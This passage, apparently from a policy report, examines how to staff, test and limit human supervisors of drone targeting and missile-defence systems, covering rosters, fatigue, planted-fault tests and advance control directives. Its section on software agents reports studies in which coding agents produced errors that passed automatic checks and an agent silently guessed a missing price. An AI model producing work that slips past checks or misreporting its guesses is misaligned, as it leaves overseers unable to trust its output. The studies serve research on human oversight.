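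The McCain's crew were moving engine control from one console to another when they accidentally transferred the steering too, and they thought they had lost steering. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from another ship, whose steering controls worked differently.

Within months, the commanders of the surface fleet told ships to adopt schedules that fit the body clock and to protect time for sleep. In 2021, GAO found that ships followed the policy unevenly and that many had too few sailors to follow it properly. Compliance may have improved since then, but an inspector should ask for sleep records rather than accept the posted watch schedule as proof.

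### Shifts on land

The 3/9 watch schedule works for people who sleep a few decks below their post. If supervisors live half an hour from a base on land, commuting twice a day would use up much of the off-duty time the schedule is meant to protect. A single daily shift with breaks away from the console suits them better, preferably at the same hours for several weeks.

Twelve-hour shifts are popular because they mean fewer handovers and more days off. In a trial reported in 2011, Karen Amendola and colleagues randomly assigned American police officers to 8-hour, 10-hour or 12-hour shifts. They found no clear difference in job performance, but officers on 12-hour shifts were sleepier and less alert at work than those on 8-hour shifts. The 10-hour group slept over half an hour more per night than the 8-hour group. Police work involves driving, walking and talking to people, which may hide a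 loss of alertness that would matter at a console. Eight hours is the safer choice for a night shift that includes the early morning.

Night teams also need protection from daylight. During operations supporting the war in Afghanistan, the crew of the carrier USS John C. Stennis worked from about 6 p.m. to 10 a.m. According to Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea*, sailors in a study on board reported sleeping less after 30 days, especially if they spent any time outside. A commander who puts a team on permanent nights should provide dark bedrooms and, where possible, transport that gets people home before full daylight.

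Supervisors also need protected time off when they change between day and night shifts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Notice JO 7210.953 Basic Watch Schedules* requires at least 10 hours off between controllers' watches and at least 12 before and after a midnight shift. Like other crew-rest rules, this gives controllers time to sleep without ensuring that they do, but it does provide the longer gap that night work needs.

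### How many people one seat needs

Someone must fill each seat for all 168 hours of the week. If each person works H hours a week, spends a share b of her duty time at the console, and loses a share a of her paid time to leave and training, then

people per seat = 168 / (H × b × (1 − a))

Someone who works 40 hours a week and spends half of that time at the console covers 20 hours, so a seat needs 8.4 people. If a fifth of everyone's time goes to leave and training, it needs 10.5. The table applies the sum to the 30 seats that would keep reviewers of a thousand targets a day about 70% busy:

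| Share of duty time at the console | People per seat, nobody away | People per seat, a fifth of time away | People for 30 seats, a fifth away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, without breaks | 4.2 | 5.25 | 158 |
| 80% (two hours on, half an hour off) | 5.25 | 6.6 | 197 |
| 67% (20 minutes on, ten off) | 6.3 | 7.9 | 237 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 10.5 | 315 |

On the most generous of these assumptions, the army needs about one trained reviewer on the payroll for every three targets a day. That is not high by military standards, given that the Air Force wanted 12 crews for each Predator control station. If a government announces 30 human reviewers without saying whether it means 30 seats or 30 people, the number at their consoles at any given time could be anywhere from three or four to 30.

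Of the factors in the table, the share of time at the console has the largest effect on the number of people needed. The FAA's controllers, for example, spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift on position. The FAA says raising this to more than five hours could make up enough of the shortage to meet current staffing targets, according to WFMD, an American radio station. Going from four hours to five would reduce the number of people needed for 30 seats from 315 to 252.

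Whether this is safe depends on what controllers do in the other four hours. If they worked two hours on and half an hour off, they would be at their positions for more than six hours, so legally required breaks of that length would account for less than half of the time away. Training and other duties probably take up some of the rest, and some may be slack that a better schedule could remove. The National Academies' *Actions from Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages* (2025) attributes the shortage to past hiring limits and to staff being in the wrong places, and says that inefficient shift schedules may have made it worse. Managers should remove idle hours before they shorten breaks, but they can't tell the two apart from a table of hours on position.

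A planner who cannot provide 315 people can justify longer spells at the console if tests show that detection does not get worse. At a post with 20 proposals an hour, two hours on and half an hour off may be good enough, and would require 118 fewer people. Dropping breaks altogether would reduce the number by another 39, which is a small gain for the risk.

### Handover

Every rotation also loses some knowledge. The departing supervisor may know that a refugee convoy has been moving along the northern road since midnight and that one drone's camera is misaligned, and she may have doubts about a building she has not yet rejected. Her replacement sees only the next proposal. In 1988, the night crew of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

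A standard handover procedure helps. In a 2014 study of nine children's hospitals, Amy Starmer and colleagues trained doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order, with a written summary, and had the incoming doctor repeat the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, without handovers taking noticeably longer. The study compared results before and after the training, so other improvements may have contributed. American air traffic controllers also brief their relief from a checklist, then stay briefly to make sure nothing was missed.

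This overlap takes time, and frequent changes multiply it. If two people spend five minutes together at each change, these are the costs:

| Spell at the console | Changes per seat per day | Extra staff time | People for 30 seats, up from 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 72 | 25% | 394 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 8% | 342 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 4% | 329 |

The last column assumes that the extra minutes are not taken from breaks. With 20-minute spells, a supervisor would spend ten minutes in handovers, five at each end, for every 20 minutes of watch. Where context matters, spells of an hour or two are therefore a sensible compromise, even if shorter spells would be better for attention alone.

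Baggage screeners can change every 20 minutes because one suitcase has little to do with the next. Supervisors in a targeting cell can change more often if the commander has them draw cases from a shared queue, finish their current case before leaving, and write their doubts in the case file. Wider knowledge, such as where the refugees are, can go on a display that everyone sees. Staggering the changes also helps. If 30 supervisors each work for an hour, one can be replaced every two minutes while the other 29 still know what has been happening. Changing whole teams is riskier, and is better done at 7 a.m., 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. than at 4 a.m., when both teams would be close to their least alert.

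### Scarce experts

The staffing requirement is hardest to meet for specialists. Keeping one lawyer or civilian-harm expert available at every hour takes 10.5 people, on the same assumptions as before. Central Command's original ten civilian-harm specialists could therefore have filled slightly less than one such position.

An army could put specialists on call instead, but someone woken three times a night loses much of the sleep the roster was meant to protect. It would be better to keep specialists for the cases that ordinary supervisors flag, and to hold those cases until morning if the target can wait, as fixed sites usually can. A small group of specialists could also cover only the hours when most of the difficult cases arrive. The commander then has to forbid certain strikes while no specialist is on duty, or the cell will go ahead without one at night.

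### Reserves for a surge

A roster that works in an average week can fail on the first day of a war. If a third of the thousand targets arrived in the first four hours, keeping reviewers busy about 70% of the time would take 60 seats, twice the usual number.

The cell with 315 people could manage this for perhaps four hours. About 60 of them are on duty at any moment, and half of those are away from the console. Calling everyone on duty to a screen would fill the 60 seats at once, but nobody would then get a break or have time for a careful handover.

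If the surge lasts a week, the commander can cancel leave and training and shorten breaks to half an hour after every two hours at the console. The same 315 people could then fill 60 seats around the clock while working only 40 hours each, provided that nobody fell ill. The smaller cell, with 158 people and no breaks, could fill only 37 seats on those hours, even without leave or training. To fill 60, its members would each have to work about 64 hours a week, all at the console. The larger roster needs its extra half so that people can sleep during a crisis.

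Chronic overtime uses up this margin in ordinary times. Reuters' David Shepardson reported that American controllers worked an average of 167 hours of overtime each in 2024, about four times as much as in 2013. According to the FAA's workforce plan, as quoted by WFMD, this leads to fatigue and burnout and eventually drives people to leave. Those who stay then have to work more overtime.

The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) explains that the FAA's staffing models estimate the controllers needed for traffic at the 90th percentile, not for average traffic. If a targeting cell needs 30 seats on an average day but 40 on the busiest tenth of days, this approach would give it at least 40 seats and 420 people. Demand would still exceed its staff on about one day in ten, and the cell would need a plan for those days that did not rely on people working faster.

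Reserves from other units can supply some of the extra people if they already know the system. The sailors on loan to the McCain were qualified on their own ship, but that did not prepare them well enough for the McCain. A reserve supervisor should work a regular watch at the actual console, perhaps once a month, and practise at the tempo she would face in a surge. The commander needs to decide in advance how many days the cell may run on shortened breaks before it brings in reserves or accepts fewer proposals, because tired supervisors are poor judges of their own fitness.

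## Test whether supervisors still catch errors

Tired supervisors judge their own fitness badly, so a commander needs other evidence that they are still checking. The log of their decisions cannot provide it, because two hundred approvals in a row could come from a supervisor who examined every proposal and found them all sound, or from one who approved them without looking. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to plant faults in the proposals and count how many each supervisor catches.

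### Threat image projection

Airports have tested baggage screeners in this way for about two decades. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately sees whether the item was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it, in case there is also a real threat. The software also alerts her if she lets a fake item through.

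Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of the fake items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports 88% at one European airport. Managers use the scores to decide who needs help. EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training, and at many airports they cannot return to the screen until they pass an image test. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

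The scores can also make it safer to try a new roster. When Buser and colleagues tested hour-long screening sessions, the national aviation authorities gave permission on condition that the researchers monitored detection regularly and stopped immediately if security was at risk. An army could test longer watches under the same conditions.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 728 screeners' scores on 1.2 million fake items over four years with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the same airport. Screeners with higher scores on the fake items also did better in the covert tests. A typical screener had about a 79% chance of catching a smuggled item, while one who scored a standard deviation higher had about an 85% chance. But screeners caught a smaller share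 of the smuggled items than of the fake ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real bombs. The scores are more useful for comparing people, or the same people at different hours.

### A test for the night shift

For the drone supervisor, an evaluator could take old proposals that a separate team has confirmed as sound and add one error to each. The coordinates might point to the building next door, or the latest satellite image might show a playground where the record lists a barracks. A computer should choose when each altered proposal appears, so that neither the supervisor nor her commander knows in advance. If they all appeared early in the day shift, the test would show only whether supervisors catch errors when rested.

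The evaluator records whether the supervisor objects and how long she takes. An objection that comes too late to stop the strike counts as a miss. The evaluator also records her objections to sound proposals, because someone who objects to everything will catch every planted fault. The airport's baggage system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags broke the rules on liquids, so the count could not be used to measure false alarms.

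The evaluator also needs to record, with each result, how long the supervisor has been on watch, the time of day, how long she has been awake, how much she slept, and how many proposals arrived in the previous hour. Without these details, the evaluator may find that she misses a fifth of the faults but not know whether she needs a break, more sleep or less work.

### How many planted faults are enough

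If a supervisor misses a share m of faults, the chance that she catches n planted faults in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

For someone who misses 10%, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 4.7%. By the usual 5% standard, 29 clean catches are therefore the fewest that can show a miss rate below 10%. The table gives the numbers for other rates:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed if she catches all | Faults needed if she misses one | Watches for a clean run, one fault each | Watches for a clean run, four faults each |
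|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29 | 8 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299 | 75 |

At one planted fault per watch and five watches a week, it takes about six weeks to plant the 29 faults needed to rule out a miss rate of 10%, and about twelve weeks to rule out 5%. Separate results for each quarter of the watch, by day and by night, would require eight sets of 29 faults and take almost a year. Baggage screeners in the trial of hour-long sessions saw about nine fake items an hour, so they reached 29 in only about three hours.

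Requiring a supervisor to catch all 29 planted faults is also a harsh test. A supervisor who misses only 2% of faults has a 44% chance of missing at least one of the 29. If the evaluator plants 46 faults and allows one miss, that supervisor's chance of failing drops to 23%. The evaluator has to set the number of faults in advance, because even a careless supervisor will eventually catch 29 in a row if she can keep trying.

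Pooling results across a team is quicker, but it hides weak members. Suppose nine supervisors miss 2% of faults and a tenth misses half. The team's average miss rate is 6.8%, which meets a 10% standard, but half the faults will still be missed when the tenth supervisor is alone at the console. Pooling is more useful for questions about the roster, such as whether detection falls in the last two hours of the night, if the evaluator compares the same people at different times.

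Ranking individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from skill rather than luck. They needed an average of 125 fake items per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A score that affects someone's job should reach at least 0.8, which took 214 items, and ideally 0.9, which took 481. An average screener saw 345 in half a year. Over the four years, scores also rose towards 90% and bunched together, so by the last half-year no screener had seen enough items for a reliability of 0.9. A commander with a few dozen results per supervisor can identify someone who is doing very badly, but has no basis for ranking the rest.

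### Trials with software agents and drones

Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a test of this kind. It planted only one command per tester, so it gave a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any individual.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 participants more than once. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks, although the instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions did, though practice may account for some of that improvement. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a test that uses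 only easy errors can overstate how well supervisors catch them.

Participants judged their own performance poorly. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The latter result comes from only six people. If the effect is real, the extra care prompted by a planted fault may wear off quickly.

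Evaluators can also use naturally occurring errors if they know the right answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company had an agent calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. A targeting cell could similarly have a second team fully recheck a random sample of approvals. If one proposal in a hundred is faulty, however, the team would have to recheck at least a hundred approvals to find each missed fault.

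Recent drone studies use other methods. *FleetScape* (2026) had six expert pilots supervise a fleet on a seven-minute inspection mission, froze the task at intervals and asked questions such as how many drones would probably stop within the next minute. This measures whether a supervisor understands the situation, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) showed participants seven-second clips of a swarm in which one drone vanished, and asked them to report its colour. Both methods could help a designer choose a display or a fleet size, but such short tasks don't show how well supervisors perform in the tenth hour of a watch. Results from drone crews on real watches, or from content moderators, seem to be scarce.

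### Approval times, overrides and sensors

Planted faults give only a few results per watch, so commanders will want signs that they can follow continuously.

**Approval times** can prove that a check did not happen. If it takes at least 20 seconds to open and compare two satellite images, a supervisor who approves within four seconds has not compared them. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been answering the radio. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but presumably part of the difference is time spent fixing the error. If a commander sets a minimum time, supervisors can meet it by waiting before they click.

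**Override rates** show how often a supervisor objects, but not whether she objects to the right proposals. They are most useful when they change suddenly. Someone who normally rejects 3% of proposals has only about a 2% chance of rejecting none of the 128 she might see in an eight-hour shift with breaks. A shift with no objections is therefore a reason to look more closely, although the software may have made fewer bad proposals than usual.

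The **psychomotor vigilance test (PVT)** measures alertness directly. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, analysed 95,493 three-minute tests that air ambulance staff took before, during and after duty. Staff failed if they made twelve or more errors, which could be slow responses or false starts. Those who reported seven to nine hours of sleep failed 1.5% of the tests they took at the start of duty, and those who reported less than four hours failed 4.5%. Failures rose with lost sleep, but staff still passed more than 95% of the tests they took after so little sleep. A fail is a good reason to take someone off duty, but a pass does not show that they are rested. Most of the researchers worked for the company that supplies the test, so they had an interest in finding it useful.

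A supervisor cannot take the PVT while she works, because the test demands several minutes of undivided attention. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* makes this point about controllers. She can take it before a shift or during a break, but even a perfect result would not show whether she trusts the machine too much.

**Eye trackers and body sensors** appeal to designers because, as Prendez notes, hit rates and response times reveal a lapse only after it has happened. An eye tracker can show that a supervisor never looked at the second image, but predicting whether she is about to miss something is much harder. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes.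 Software using these recordings correctly predicted whether the next response would be slow or fast at best 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Dissanayake's experiment, heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish people who caught the hidden error from those who missed it.

Some laboratories report accuracies above 90% for models that predict vigilance lapses. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found that most of the predictive models came from small simulator experiments that trained and tested them on the same people. No study had validated a predictive model on live shifts. Aich and colleagues ask for tests on new people and on real shifts, published rates of missed lapses and false alarms, and a defined response to each alarm. None of the 34 studies met all these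 criteria.

False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good sensor. Suppose a supervisor is inattentive for three minutes in every hour, and a sensor raises an alarm in 90% of those minutes but also in 10% of the others. It would produce about 2.7 correct alarms and 5.7 false ones an hour, and the supervisor would soon learn to ignore it.

### Objections to planted faults

Planted faults make errors more common and therefore easier to catch. In a simulated surveillance task, participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but only 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. If one real proposal in a hundred is faulty and the evaluator adds three planted faults per hundred, the supervisor sees about four times as many faults as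 before, so her score overstates how well she would do without the test.

That is partly an advantage, because she should also catch more real faults as long as the planting continues. An organisation should keep planting faults permanently instead of testing once a year and assuming the result holds until the next test. Occasional unannounced tests at a much lower rate can show how much the regular score overstates her performance, but they take a long time to produce enough results.

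Four planted faults in an eight-hour shift, at two minutes each, add only eight minutes of work. A team that is already falling behind cannot spare even that, but its commander doesn't need the test because the queue already shows that the team is overloaded.

It is harder to stop people from learning to recognise planted errors. In Riz à Porta's study, professional screeners rated 34% of the images as unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the software had put the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had put the item in a bag. A screener who looks for these flaws can score well and still miss a real bomb. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reusing errors the system has made, replacing them regularly and removing any that nearly everyone catches, but they cannot plant a kind of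 error that nobody has thought of.

In live weapons use, a planted fault could kill someone. The Patriot battery that shot down a U.S. Navy jet in April 2003 was responding to a false missile on its display, and nobody should deliberately plant one while the launchers are armed. A targeting cell with time to spare could mix planted proposals into the real queue if a separate system, which the supervisor's approval cannot override, keeps them from ever reaching a weapon. Even then, the supervisor might mistake a real threat for a test and reject it. For missile defence and other urgent work, evaluators should use simulators or recordings on disconnected consoles, at wartime tempo and at the hours when people are most tired. Crews will know it is an exercise and probably try harder, so the results will be closer to their best performance than to their performance on an ordinary night.

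### When to relieve a supervisor or stop the watch

A commander should set the limits before the watch begins. If each watch includes four planted faults and a supervisor who misses two is relieved, a supervisor who normally misses 5% of faults would reach that limit on about one watch in 70, while one who is missing half would reach it on about two in three. The numbers below are starting points, to be adjusted as the post gathers results.

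Relieve the supervisor if:

- she will have been awake for more than 16 hours by the end of the watch
- she fails a PVT before the watch or during a break
- she misses two planted faults in one watch
- she repeatedly approves proposals faster than anyone could read them, and continues after a warning
- she asks for relief, whatever her test results

Stop accepting new proposals if:

- cases are waiting so long that a refusal would come too late
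- the supervisor needs relief and no rested replacement is available
- the stop control, the link to the weapon or the independent source of evidence has failed
- several supervisors miss planted faults within the same hour

When a supervisor misses a planted error, a second person should recheck everything the supervisor has approved since last catching one, starting with approvals that can still be cancelled.

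## Slow the system or make the decision in advance

Relieving a supervisor or stopping the watch deals with one bad night. If a post reaches those limits week after week and cannot get more staff, the commander has to reduce the demands that the system places on its supervisors. The commander can make the system wait for them, show them only some of the cases, or decide in advance what it may do. None of these options restores all four conditions of control.

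### Cap the rate

A rate cap limits how many cases the software sends a supervisor per hour and holds the rest until she is free. If a proper check takes two minutes and she should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the cap is 21 cases an hour. Late at night, when the same check might take her three minutes, the cap should drop to 14.

The cap gives her time, but it doesn't make her more alert or improve her information, and some targets are lost. If 30 proposals arrive per hour, nine go on hold each hour, and 72 are waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift. Most of these will never reach her unless the tempo falls, so the commander needs a rule for discarding them, for example once the evidence is too old to rely on. Flying fewer drones is better, because she is tempted to hurry when she can see a backlog.

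Commanders will be most tempted to lift a cap in the situations where they most need it. If staff could switch it off with one click, they would probably bypass it, just as officials, by CNN's account, skipped the warnings before the Minab strike. Raising the cap should require approval from a named officer outside the cell and leave a record.

### When nobody answers

A cap also fails if the system stops waiting for the operator's answer. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes such a case in a scenario for West Point's Modern War Institute. A Reaper drone sends its operators a request to strike a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone has received neither approval nor refusal, and it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The strike had seemed to require a person's approval, but the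 operator could only veto it.

Whether a system acts or waits by default matters most when its supervisor is late or asleep. Suppose that a share p of the unanswered cases is faulty, and that acting on a faulty case does R times as much harm as failing to act on a sound one. Acting by default does less harm only if

R < (1 − p)/p

If 1% of unanswered cases are faulty, R must be below 99. But unanswered cases are unlikely to be typical, because a supervisor tends to settle the easy ones quickly and hesitate over those that trouble her. If 10% are faulty, R must be below 9. Most people would say that killing six bystanders is at least nine times as bad as letting one vehicle escape.

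The system should therefore wait for the supervisor's approval before a strike. This preserves her control because she doesn't have to act to prevent a mistake. Missile defence is the main exception. In other cases the machine can do something harmless while it waits. A drone can keep following the vehicle, and a self-driving car can often pull over. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the software can also pass the request to a second one, since silence may be the first sign that she has fallen asleep.

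### Sort the cases

Treating every case alike wastes time on those that need little checking. With 30 proposals an hour at two minutes each, a supervisor is busy all the time. Suppose 20 of them concern fixed sites that a colleague examined earlier the same day, and she needs only 30 seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. She can then spend three minutes on each of the other ten and still be busy only 67% of the time. If most of the faults are among those ten, faults will also be more common there, which makes them easier to catch.

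As with filters for software agents, the benefit depends on sorting the cases correctly. The school in Minab stood on a fixed site that American records had listed for years, so a careless rule would have sent it for a quick check. The rule should be based on the age of the evidence and require a full check for any site without a recent image. Because strikes are irreversible, every one should still be checked, even if sorting makes some checks shorter.

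A government can also sort whole missions. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, adapted five levels of control from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who decides | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
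| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Targets planned in advance, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Defence against incoming weapons |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within limits set beforehand | Only if area and time are so narrow that the decision is clearly a person's |

States would have to agree on each exception to the first two levels. The exceptions depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that loiters, learns during use or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, which favours levels 1 and 2. In a later version, Amoroso and Tamburrini narrowed level 4 to defences that fire only at materiel.

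This is more practical than applying one standard to both a missile shield and a drone over a city. They also expect it to tie the tempo of attacks to human reaction times. It would do so only if supervisors took the time they needed, and the levels don't limit how many choices one person may face per hour. In April 2026, the chair of the UN expert group called for similarly flexible "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Governments would still have to decide which level each context requires.

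### Decide in advance

When decisions come too fast to make individually, a commander can make one larger decision beforehand. The commander sets the area, the period, the type of target and how much harm to accept, and the system acts within those limits. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell did something similar when they chose plays for groups of robots instead of directing each robot.

Armed forces have relied on such decisions for decades. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo at passing submarines but ignored surface ships. The Pentagon was more cautious about an air-launched munition designed to search for its own targets on land, which passed its tests but never entered service. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary quoted in the monograph, says leaders feared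 it would hit unintended targets, especially as the search area or duration grew.

Deveraux wants military staffs to complete a checklist before launching an autonomous weapon. The checklist would cover flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. By Deveraux's account, a weapon that cannot do so must obtain new guidance, or else return to base or destroy itself. The directive leaves the actual limits to commanders. Its wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

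The fullest proposal for putting such decisions in writing comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives that say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would do the same for a machine that acts too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to follow. Devitt suggests nine entries:

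- what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and team it needs
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for which function
- safety procedures
- how to recover a damaged machine
- what it must record for later review

An expiry time is not a separate entry, although Devitt describes these directives as covering a specified period. It deserves its own line.

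Before signing, the commander would rehearse with the system in a simulator. Devitt would slow down a fast system, such as one that counters cyberattacks, so that the commander could work through each of its decisions. She would speed up a slow one, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol. Legal, technical and operational experts would take part. The first directive would take a lot of work, but Devitt expects armies to build up a library of directives that they can adapt.

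When a decision is made in advance, people can take their time and make it after a night's sleep. But whoever signs off on it knows only what was true at the time. If nobody can recall the system afterwards, people also lose the power to change what it does.

Trabucco looks further back than the commander's decision. In her scenario, designers had built the drone and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas, so she thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises her three later articles on designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and the display, commanders set the limits, and operators guide, observe and stop the system. She argues that a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that operators in some ways have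 the least control.

But an engineer who chose the training data five years ago cannot know whether a school has opened since. Amoroso and Tamburrini object on similar grounds to a Dutch proposal that treats control at the planning stage as enough. They argue that the state owes civilians care throughout an attack, and that it may be unable to fulfil that duty after launch.

Deveraux goes further than Trabucco and says that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon and decide when to use it. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it is useless as a test of control because every weapon would pass.

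### Thirty seconds to defend a ship

Suppose that a battery on a warship defends it against missiles that skim the sea. After an alert, the supervisor has 30 seconds before it is too late to launch an interceptor. A proper check of the object's height, speed, course and transponder signal takes her 20 seconds. Her captain could set up the battery in three ways:

- With **approval of each shot**, it fires only when she agrees.
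- With **a veto**, it fires at the end of the 30 seconds unless she stops it.
- With **an hourly permission**, it fires by itself at objects that match a narrow description and needs her approval for anything else.

The permission might cover objects in a 60-degree sector facing the hostile coast that head for the ship below 50 metres at more than 250 metres a second, and allow at most eight launches. An airliner can reach that speed at cruising height, but below 50 metres it is landing or taking off at roughly a third of that speed.

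| Event | Approval of each shot | Veto | Hourly permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software labels an airliner a missile | Fires only if she wrongly approves | Fires unless she stops it | Fires only if she wrongly approves |
| The same, while she is asleep | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Four sea-skimming missiles arrive together | Fires at one, if she checks properly | Fires at all four | Fires at all four |
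| A missile dives from high altitude | Fires only if she approves in time | Fires | Fires only if she approves in time |
| Software labels a low, fast friendly jet a missile | Fires only if she wrongly approves | Fires unless she stops it | Fires, unless the permission excludes its route |

Requiring her to approve each shot works when there is only one object. When four arrive together, she has time to check only one, and she will be under great pressure to approve the rest without checking them. A veto protects the ship but does little to protect anyone else in a crowded sky. If one of the four objects is a civil aircraft and she checks one object at random, she has a 25% chance of choosing the aircraft. If her checks catch 85% of errors, the chance that she saves it is about 21%.

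The hourly permission protects the airliner even if she is asleep, as long as the radar measures the plane's height and speed correctly. It would not stop the battery from firing at a false missile like the one that appeared on Patriot displays in April 2003, if it matched the description. Requiring a second kind of sensor to detect the same object would catch many such errors. The description also has to be narrow, unlike the Patriot criteria that the British Tornado met in 2003.

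Permission given in advance also does not prevent mistakes in the cases it leaves to people. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and believed it was descending, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. The captain had a little under four minutes to decide after he first saw it as a possible threat. An automatic battery with the limits above would not have fired on the airliner on its own, but the captain could still have ordered the shot.

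Combining the permission with a veto is probably the best arrangement. The battery fires by itself only within the limits, and waits until the last useful moment so that the supervisor can stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some defensive reactions are too fast for people to follow. They suggest colouring each object on the display by how closely it resembles a known projectile, which would help the supervisor choose what to check first.

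The captain must also decide what happens if nobody renews the permission. Shutting the battery down could leave the ship undefended because an officer fell asleep, while letting it carry on as before would make the expiry time meaningless. An alarm could sound ten minutes before the hour ends and call a second officer if the first does not respond. If neither responds and the ship is in quiet waters, the battery could go back to requiring approval. Under serious threat, it could keep only a short-range gun active against objects about to hit the ship.

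### When a permission is too broad

Advance permission can end up covering events that nobody foresaw. Medicine offers some support for this objection. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness takes unexpected turns and people cannot discuss every possibility beforehand. War is hardly more predictable. An officer who signs an order at noon may find by midnight that the system, acting on her order, has attacked something she never considered.

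Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few planned functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement. These differences help only if the limits are tight and the permission expires quickly. The ship's permission is never more than an hour old, whereas a patient may sign a directive years before doctors need it.

To see how much the length matters, suppose an event that should change the permission, such as the reopening of an air route, happens every 12 hours on average. If these events occur at random, the chance that at least one happens before a T-hour permission expires is 1 − e^(−T/12). The table assumes that each renewal takes five minutes and that nobody corrects the permission before it expires.

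| Length of permission | Staff time for renewals per day | Chance that it goes out of date before it expires | Share of time it is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 8% | 4% |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 28% | 15% |
| 8 hours | 15 minutes | 49% | 27% |
| 24 hours | 5 minutes | 86% | 57% |

Hourly renewal is feasible on a ship under threat, but 24 nearly identical forms a day could easily cause approval fatigue. The officer should therefore have to enter the current air routes and friendly flights each time, rather than click "renew". Evaluators can plant an outdated route in some of the drafts on a training console. The officer should also be rested and know the local situation. Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to release weapons at unnecessarily high levels, and an admiral who renewed permissions for twenty ships would probably know little about the traffic around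 each.

Area matters as much as time. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) considers a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks for 24 hours. It might find one in an open field or in a busy street, so the commander cannot judge the likely harm to civilians beforehand. Limiting the search to five square miles and two hours would reduce the product of area and time to 1/240 of its original value, and the commander could look at nearly every street.

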